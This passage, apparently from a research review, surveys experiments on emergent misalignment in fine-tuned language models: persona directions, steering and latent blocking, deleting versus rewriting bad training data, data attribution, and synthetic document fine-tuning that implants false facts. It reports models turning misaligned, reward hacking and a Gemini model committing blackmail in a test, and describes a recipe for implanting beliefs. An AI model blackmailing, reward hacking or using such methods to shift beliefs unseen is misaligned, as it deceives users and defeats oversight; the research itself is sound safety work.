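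### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only strengthens something the model already has, researchers should be able to find it beforehand. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker.

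Nadaf repeated this in four domains and, in each, kept the subspace formed by the four main directions of difference. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, while unrelated ones would overlap by less than 0.001. Their shared part was mostly distinct from a similar set of directions for writing style.

Nadaf added the shared directions to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice. As the strength of the addition increased, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same size had no such effect. The fine-tuned model used for comparison gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Projecting the directions out of its activations as it answered removed only about 36% of its misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). The rest may depend on other directions,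 or this way of removing directions may be too weak.

The experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining, because the model had already been trained to follow instructions. Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that they did. Their direction separated misaligned from aligned answers in the base model, before any instruction training, with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also transplanted a direction between versions of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their pretraining. This produced 2.8% misaligned answers, a small but real increase over the roughly 1.1% for random directions.

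The two papers report different amounts of overlap between the effects of different kinds of bad training. Nadaf found that training on bad medical, financial and sports advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the fact that activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowered the similarity between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After this correction, even the most similar pair, code and medicine, reached only 0.27. They describe the persona as a partly shared subspace rather than one universal direction. If so, a correction built from one kind of bad data may miss much of the effect of another.

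### Negative steering across models and domains

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of correction generalizes. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17% to 35% of the models' responses to general questions misaligned. They then subtracted features that promote misalignment, or added features that this training had made less active.

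Subtracting a feature associated with megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1% in all three domains. Adding a feature associated with claims about being an assistant reduced it from 22.9% to 1.7% in the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B. These are among the best results from many features and steering strengths. Each rate comes from 240 answers to eight questions, so 1.7% is four answers.

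How strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well subtracting it corrected misalignment. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, the features that most strongly caused misalignment in a well-behaved model failed to correct the misaligned versions across domains. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment. Models trained on bad security answers were the hardest to correct.

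Steering towards a good trait can also leave other faults in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%, and then steered it towards honesty. The steered model scored 75% to 79% on an honesty test, compared with 56% before the fine-tuning, but its misalignment rate was still 21% to 24%. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), subtracting a misalignment direction from a model that handles images and text helped moderately, though less than further fine-tuning on harmless examples.

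The bad training in Vetter and colleagues' study made the models less coherent, and steering did not reverse this. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, give a reason to expect damage that steering along a single direction cannot undo. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning both moves the model towards a darker character and weakens its ability to represent different characters. Subtracting the darker character may not restore that ability.

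### Steering during training

Researchers can also steer a model during fine-tuning to influence what its weights learn, then stop steering before they test it. Drake and Eberstadt tried this in two ways and got very different results.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They projected the persona direction out of the activations throughout training. In the other, they trained all the weights on bad medical advice and subtracted the persona direction. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after the steering stopped.

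| Training | Model size | Operation | Without steering | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, low-rank (first run) | 32 billion | Projected out | 4.75 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Bad medical advice, all weights (first run) | 7 billion | Subtracted | 24.0 | 51.2 | 15.5 |
| Bad medical advice, all weights (mean of three runs) | 7 billion | Subtracted | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 (range) |
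| Bad medical advice, all weights (mean of three runs) | 32 billion | Subtracted | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |

The reduction from 4.75% to 1.6% was repeated in two more runs, which ended at 0.75% and 1.1%. The model also kept most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% when the researchers projected out a random direction. The rise from 24% to 51%, which Nadaf also cites, comes from a single run on the smaller model. Repeated runs also showed this rise, but the effect was much weaker in the larger model.

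Drake and Eberstadt think the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, compensates for the subtraction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model fits the bad medical advice best when the later layers receive a score of 7. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights must produce 11 for the later layers to still receive 7, and the score stays at 11 once the subtraction stops. Runjin Chen and colleagues had done the reverse in 2025. They added the direction of an unwanted trait during training, so that the weights had to change less towards that trait to fit the data.

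Projection creates no such pressure, because the later layers receive a score of 0 whatever the weights produce. Nadaf therefore stresses that subtraction and projection are different operations. Drake and Eberstadt place more emphasis on the training data. Insecure code never states a harmful aim, and they found that a model could easily fit it by moving towards the persona. Without that shortcut, the model learned the coding habit separately. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and they argue that in this case the persona is one part of a solution spread over many directions, so the optimiser counteracts steering against it.

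Their two experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they differ in the operation, the data and the number of weights trained. One of Nadaf's results favours the first explanation. Nadaf projected the persona directions out while training a 14-billion-weight model on bad advice, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. That model's training data was also openly harmful, but Nadaf used low-rank fine-tuning, so the number of weights trained could still matter. Projecting the direction out while training all the weights on bad medical advice would be a more direct test.

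Nadaf also applied the same idea to the weights, with little success. Preventing the weights that write to the shared activations from changing along the persona directions left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In another test, Nadaf edited the persona directions out of a fine-tuned model's weights and measured how much of them it took to bring the misalignment back. By this test, the edit had not erased the disposition, because the edited model needed no more of them than the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of what came back lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

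### How misalignment returns under latent blocking

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalise a model during fine-tuning only when it strengthens particular features. They chose 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and correct misalignment, and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ · mean of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over the chosen features. The penalty applies to increases in activity, or to decreases for features that bad training makes less active, so it does not penalize changes in the harmless direction.

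Without a penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's general answers misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. The strongest cut it to 2.8%, but left 12% of answers incoherent. Features chosen from the financial case also worked for other kinds of bad data. Across six kinds of bad data, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

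Those results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the layers after the blocked one, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to compensate for the block. The misalignment disappeared when they copied the original model's activations into the blocked layer as the model wrote each token, so its cause was already present at that layer.

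The most likely explanation is that training relied on other features with the same effect. A new search of the same layer found more features that could control misalignment, and blocking them along with the first 20 kept the misalignment rate lower during long training. In AGM terms, this is a little like a belief with several kernels, which survives until the agent has cut every one. But training can keep creating new routes to misalignment, so a fixed list of blocked features may never be complete.

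### Coherence and lost abilities

Strong steering can make a model write nonsense, which can be mistaken for an improvement in its values. Drake and Eberstadt count a response as misaligned only if it is coherent, and report misaligned responses as a share of all responses. When they projected the evil-prompt direction out of every layer of a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 7.6%. But only 26% of its responses were coherent, and about 29% of those were misaligned, roughly the same proportion as without steering. Projecting out the model's own persona direction in a few layers worked better, reducing the rate from 21.4% to 9.8% with no such loss of coherence.

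Nadaf's experiments show a different drawback. The projection that prevented misalignment altogether also reduced the model's adherence to its narrow task, which was to give reckless advice in the domain it was trained on. Adherence fell from 0.90 to 0. Losing that habit would normally be welcome. Nadaf also points out that the two measures aren't independent, since both come from the same ratings of how aligned an answer is.

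The downside is easier to see in a test of whether the model could portray a capable but malicious author when asked. Preventing fine-tuning from changing a related set of weight directions lowered the model's score from 9.31 to 3.50, while the same restriction on random directions gave a score of 9.56. A model needs this ability to write a convincing villain, and having it is different from having the villain's values.

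## Deleting, correcting or outweighing the training data behind a bad disposition

Steering leaves the training data unchanged, but a developer who can retrain the model can change the data instead. They can delete the examples that teach a bad disposition, rewrite them to show good behaviour, or keep them and add enough good examples to outweigh them. Deletion before training is the most thorough form of erasing, adding good examples is a form of reweighting, and rewriting combines the two. Researchers can compare erasing and reweighting most directly by training otherwise identical models on each version of the data.

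### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, all trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

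The first model trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers used a list of key terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total amount of text the same. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% machine-written documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. These showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other, often with an explanation of why the AI had rejected the bad option.

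The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in 2,671 questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters, to see whether any effect would carry over to new topics. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning. It includes a fifth model, which had both the filtering and the documents about good behaviour.

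| Pretraining text | Topics covered by the added documents | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, with good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 |
| Filtered, with good AI behaviour added | 4 | 4 |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both gave the lowest rates of bad actions, though filtering lowered them by only a few points more than good examples alone. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is better described as a weak preference for the good action than as a bad disposition, and the 51% after bad examples were added as indifference.

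The comparison favours the added text because Tice and colleagues wrote it about the kinds of situation that the test covers, whereas the filter removed AI discussion of every kind. They also tried adding stories in which an AI is a good character, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well. They acknowledge that the added text's similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. The held-out questions cover new topics but have the same two-option format and come from the same literature on AI risk.

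All four main models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour. The model trained on examples of bad AI behaviour fell between the two. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. But the same model had already improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while documents about bad behaviour were still appearing in its training data at the same rate, and nobody has explained why. When the researchers added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the models stayed more misaligned after fine-tuning. The cost of pretraining limited the researchers to one run per condition, so part of this pattern could be chance.

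Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training also worked. With 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth of the original amount, the fine-tuned model chose the bad action only 2 percentage points more often than when the examples were present throughout. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 47% when the examples came late, to 45% when they were present throughout, and to 48% with filtering. The added documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

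### Toxic text and later control

The surprising result for the model trained on text about bad behaviour resembles an earlier finding about toxic language, which O'Brien and colleagues discussed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on too little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, which makes it hard to remove later.

A network has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If v_i is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

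E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j other than i

Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Subtracting 4 units of toxicity also moves the activations 3.2 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 0.8 units. Li and colleagues found, in a tiny network that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, that features with little training data were more entangled than the rest and became less entangled as they became more common.

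The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The forum text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Versions trained on more forum text were better at recognising toxic statements. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations in different parts of each model. Adding forum text raised the classifiers' average accuracy only slightly, but it increased the number of parts from which they could detect toxicity very accurately. The researchers' steering method acts only on those parts.

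The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% forum text. Toxicity is an automatic rating, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from one benchmark. Loss on ordinary text measures damage to general ability, and lower is better.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
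| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on forum text was more toxic than the clean model. With every correction it was less toxic, although the difference was under 2 points after supervised fine-tuning. Weak steering of the forum-trained model reduced toxicity further than strong steering of the clean one and did much less damage, so the forum-trained model's advantage was not just because steering acted more strongly on it. However, strong steering greatly raised the forum-trained model's loss, to 3.23.

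With steering, toxicity was lowest when forum text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, toxicity was lowest at 15%. These percentages may be specific to a model with a billion weights trained on about 20 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own.

The result also depends on the steering staying in place, and someone who has the weights can switch it off and get the more toxic model. The researchers also attacked both models with an automated search for prompts that bring out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the more toxic one. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the more toxic one.

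### Deleting or rewriting the same fine-tuning examples

Pretraining experiments can't easily compare deletion with rewriting, because the filtered text and the added text are about different things. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares them on identical examples. The training data were 6,849 bad answers to medical questions, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,849 ordinary chats. Epifano chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model replace each with a correct answer to the same question. He then trained Qwen2.5-14B on each version of the data for the same number of steps, with three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers to 56 general questions that a judge model rated as misaligned. It was 28.5% when the data were unchanged.

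| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Deleting half the bad answers lowered misalignment by about 2 points, while rewriting the same half lowered it by about 14. When 25% of the bad answers were changed, rewriting lowered misalignment by 7.3 points more than deleting did, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 13.2. At 10%, three runs were too few to establish a difference between the two methods.

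Part of the gap arises because the number of training steps was fixed, so a model with fewer examples trained on each one more often. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers therefore reduced how often the model trained on bad answers by only about 14%, while rewriting them reduced it by the full 25%. To control for this, Epifano deleted the quarter and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. That model gave misaligned answers 23.1% of the time, between the results for deletion and rewriting. In a second set of three runs, the control had a similar advantage over deletion. Rewriting did better than the control in both sets, but the difference was statistically clear only in the first.

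Further controls tested what it is about the new answers that helps:

- Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice gave 29.6%, so new wording alone showed no benefit.
- Correct answers that came with the dataset did about as well as the rewriting model's answers, at 25.1% and 24.8%.
- After deletion of the quarter, model-written answers to unrelated questions about bicycles, pets and home repairs gave 21.8%. The original human answers to those questions gave 26.3%, hardly better than deletion alone.
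- Telling the rewriting model to answer as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant made no measurable difference on these unrelated questions.

Epifano also added the careful answers to unrelated questions without deleting anything, which is outweighing alone. The result was 22.7%, and the improvement was about two-thirds of that from rewriting. Deleting the quarter as well gave about 21%. Deletion contributed a point or two with or without good examples, close to what Tice and colleagues' filter contributed on top of their added documents. But the unrelated answers did not measurably improve the model's medical advice, while rewriting improved it by 17 points out of 100.

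Rewriting also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points on risky financial advice. In a test on reward hacking, deleting a quarter of the hacking examples left the model's hacking score unchanged at about 63 out of 100. Replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered the score by 21 points, just short of the 21.3-point threshold for success that Epifano had set in advance.

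Training on correct answers also repaired a model that had already learned from bad ones. After 107 more training steps on the rewritten answers, misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and the same amount of training on ordinary chat lowered it to 14.9%. A developer with a finished model therefore may not need to find the harmful examples to correct it.

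These are small experiments. Epifano trained only a minimal set of added weights in one layer and did not check whether misalignment survived on prompts that resemble the bad training data. Such prompts may still bring out misalignment despite the low rates.

A simple explanation fits the main result. After deletion, every medical answer left in the data is bad, so nothing in the training contradicts the inference that the assistant gives harmful advice. After rewriting, a quarter or half of the medical answers contradict it. As an illustration only, deletion resembles contraction in AGM terms, and rewriting resembles revision.

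### Finding the examples to blame

Epifano chose the bad answers at random, and a developer might do better by deleting the ones that matter most. Data attribution tries to find them by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Influence functions, the classic approach, ask how the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

dφ/dw = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

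Here φ measures the behaviour, w is how much the example counts, ∇φ is the direction in which changing the model's weights most increases the behaviour, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the example. H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. An example gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it (one common method is EK-FAC) or leave it out and compare the two gradients. Methods that need less compute look for examples whose activations resemble those associated with the behaviour, or have another language model rate each example.

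To test such a ranking, researchers delete the top examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour falls further than it does after deleting the same number at random. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, did this for seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning on about 25,000 documents, including a liberal lean, heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. Except for refusing harmful requests, deleting the top 10% or 25% generally reduced the behaviours no more than random deletion did. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% ranked most responsible did not make the model say it less.

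The rankings themselves had some use. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats and used each method to choose 6,000 documents to delete.

| How they chose the deleted documents | Share of deleted documents that were harmful | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | n/a | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
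| Similar activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Rating by a language model | 97% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

Deletion thus removed the misalignment completely when it caught nearly all the harmful examples. They argue that the results differed because the risky advice taught the model something new, whereas most of the seven behaviours already belonged to an assistant character the model had picked up before fine-tuning. On this account, almost any fine-tuning could bring out that character and all its behaviours. In support, they found that models fine-tuned only on coding or reasoning problems showed every behaviour except refusal, though some more weakly. Deletion also worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-style text.

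In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 pieces of career advice, all of them harmful, which made 45% of its answers misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the data barely changed this. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each figure averages 12 training runs. *Concept Influence* also notes that examples within one harmful category differ in how misaligned they make a model.

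Attribution therefore beat chance here, but by only 5 points. The likely reason is that the bad examples were highly redundant. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the advice, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as the full set, so deleting a fifth or even half of the bad examples leaves many times more than it takes to misalign the model. This would also explain why partial deletion did so little in Epifano's experiments.

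An attribution method can also work on the groups of examples used to tune it but fail on new groups. Epifano tuned several methods on ten groups, and the best one's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effect of deleting each group. On 20 new random groups, the correlation was −0.05. This was a hard test, because the measured effects were noisy and the random groups contained similar amounts of bad advice. Still, simply having a language model rate how harmful each answer was identified better examples to rewrite than attribution did, for a few dollars.

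Targeted deletion has reduced at least one harmful behaviour that nobody trained into a model on purpose. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined Olmo 2 7B, which had learned during preference training to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The paper traced the behaviour to pairs of answers in the training data, many of which labelled a harmful answer as better than a refusal. Removing the 30,000 pairs most strongly linked to the behaviour, 8% of the total, cut it by 63%. Swapping the labels instead, so that the refusal counted as better, cut it by 78% but slightly lowered the model's maths score. The largest reduction, 84%, came from a much less selective deletion, which removed every pair containing an answer from any of four of the 20 models that had written the answers.

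Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) compared deletion with replacement in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a larger Gemini model. The fine-tuned model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from other companies' models. The date confusion also disappeared when the researchers replaced only the Gemini answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. The blackmail disappeared when they replaced only those to the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

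The team thinks that when the obvious examples are gone, the model learns the trait from related behaviour in the remaining answers instead. They do not know whether it learns from mild versions of the trait that the filter missed or infers a general character from all the answers together. Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In one Anthropic experiment, a model became fond of owls after training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. Google DeepMind considers this an unlikely cause of the Gemini results, because subliminal learning requires the two models to have started from the same initial weights, and these had not.

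These experiments suggest that deletion works when the behaviour comes from a limited set of examples and the developer can find nearly all of them. Replacement depends less on finding every bad example, because each new answer also counteracts the ones the developer missed. But it doesn't always work. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold markings from their training documents, the model used bold type as often as before.

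### Whether a model must know what wrongdoing is

Some researchers generalise from the results on toxic text and AI discussion. They argue that a model has to know what wrongdoing is to avoid it, so deleting examples of bad behaviour can make the model worse. On this view, a model needs to have seen examples of bad behaviour to represent it well, and it needs a good representation to be trained or steered away from that behaviour.

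Li and colleagues provide evidence for both steps, finding that forum text made toxicity easier to detect in the activations and made every correction more effective. Nothing in that text labelled the abuse as wrong, so the models evidently benefited from exposure alone. Epifano cites a related result by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, who found that rephrasing unsafe pretraining text made a model more resistant to attack than filtering out the text did.

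Tice and colleagues offer weaker support. They suggest that their filtered model did worse than the models given good examples because its training data included almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it had not learned what could go wrong. On a personality test with questions such as how an AI would respond to a request to ruin a business rival, the filtered model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. The researchers think this happened because the filtered model had not learned how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

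But on their main test, the filtered model chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered one, by 14 points on the covered topics and 18 on the held-out ones. Ignorance would have moved its rate towards 50%, but the rate moved further away. If a model needed ordinary writing about misbehaving AI to behave well, removing that writing should have made its behaviour worse. The model trained on filtered text and good examples did best.

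However, many of that model's added documents described a bad option and an AI that rejected it, so the model had still been exposed to wrongdoing. The result therefore counts against the version of the argument that says a model benefits from unselected text in which AI systems misbehave. A narrower version may still be true, that a model benefits from reading about misconduct in a context that explains why to avoid it.

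Epifano's results suggest that even this is unnecessary for some corrections. The rewritten answers contained only good medical advice, with no discussion of harm or contrast with the bad answers, and they still reduced misalignment on general questions. But Qwen2.5 had already gone through ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, which must have included many descriptions of harmful conduct. The experiment therefore shows that a correction need not teach a model about wrongdoing again, but not what would happen in a model that had never learned about it.

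A more direct test would start from filtered pretraining text and add two sets of documents matched in length, situations and good actions. One set would describe the rejected bad option and the other would leave it out. Tice and colleagues' stories about good AI characters come closest to the second set, but they also differ from the main documents in genre, setting and how much of their text is about the AI.

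The argument is also about recognising bad conduct, and a model can do that without all the knowledge that would help it behave badly. It can refuse to help with a chemical weapon without knowing how to make one. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) lowered a model's accuracy on questions about such weapons by 33% relative to chance, and the model kept its useful abilities. Tice and colleagues make a similar exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. They suggest filtering these accounts selectively, while adding good examples and putting existing accounts of AI misbehaviour in a context that explains them.

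## Training on documents to make a belief or value more firmly held

Text about well-behaved AI can shape a model during pretraining, but most corrections have to be made to an existing model. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains such a model on generated texts that treat a fact or principle as true. It is a form of reweighting because it adds content meant to outweigh what the model learned before, rather than delete it. Researchers have tested most carefully how firmly models hold false facts implanted this way, because the right answer is known and the model's old belief conflicts with the new one.

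### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They describe a world in which the fact is true, in several paragraphs that include background, supporting reasons and consequences.
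2. A language model lists kinds of documents that this world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them once.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tune the model to predict this text, as in pretraining, but do not train it to produce the marker.

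A standard run used 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, which together cost about $80 to write. The third step makes the model less likely to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions, which it tended to do without the marker and the web pages.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, keeping the total at 40,000, the model did about as well on direct questions about the fact. It did much worse on tasks where it had to apply the fact without a reminder.

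### Testing how deeply a model believes a fact

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. For the cake example, they asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend partly on how hot the ovens run.

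The second is robustness to challenge. One prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. Another asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third test, a second language model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

The third is internal representation. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They then checked whether the probes classified the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false.

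They compared SDF with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the best one. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights so that the model links a subject to a new answer. Prompted models applied the false facts widely, and the probes mostly classified those facts as true, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every test. It is designed for short associations, such as a country and its capital, and a fact with background and consequences is hard to break into such associations.

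SDF did well on all three measures for most facts. Some of the fine-tuned models tried to persuade their opponent in the debate, citing details from the documents. Giving Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, more time to reason made little difference. It changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues caution that future training might teach models to question their own beliefs, which current training may not do.

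Most of the facts that failed to take hold contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers sorted the facts by plausibility. They also trained a stricter probe to find any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements, testing it on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false facts implanted at once.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Behaviour after SDF | Stricter probe |
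|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Believed, though often plausible to the model beforehand | Missed all of them |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Believed, mostly even when challenged | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Believed, mostly even when challenged | Detected |
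| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned when challenged | Detected |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. However, a probe that detects an implanted fact does not necessarily detect disbelief. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of this difference.

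The log-probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well whether SDF would work, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the egregious facts needed more.

Warning the model that the documents were false did little to prevent belief. When each document began with a notice that somebody had inserted it to make language models believe something false, the model's belief weakened only for the egregious facts. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a fact was true, it did not believe the fact once they removed the instructions. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Training on a value could fail in the same way if the model learned to portray a character with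 that value without adopting it.

### Belief that depends on a prompt

SDF normally needs a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact, in tags, before each document, so that the model learned to continue as though the tagged fact were true. They then tested it on new facts.

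They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that showed belief rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model used most kinds of new facts nearly as often as models trained separately on each one. Events dated after its training data ended were an exception, because the model had no earlier information about them and tended to cite the prompt as the source.

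The belief was weaker when a user asked whether the model was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed. The model held on to the fact more often than the original model with the same prompt, but less often than models given ordinary SDF. Extra training that rewarded the model for using a fact without citing the prompt narrowed this gap but did not close it. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward makes the belief rate harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more strongly.

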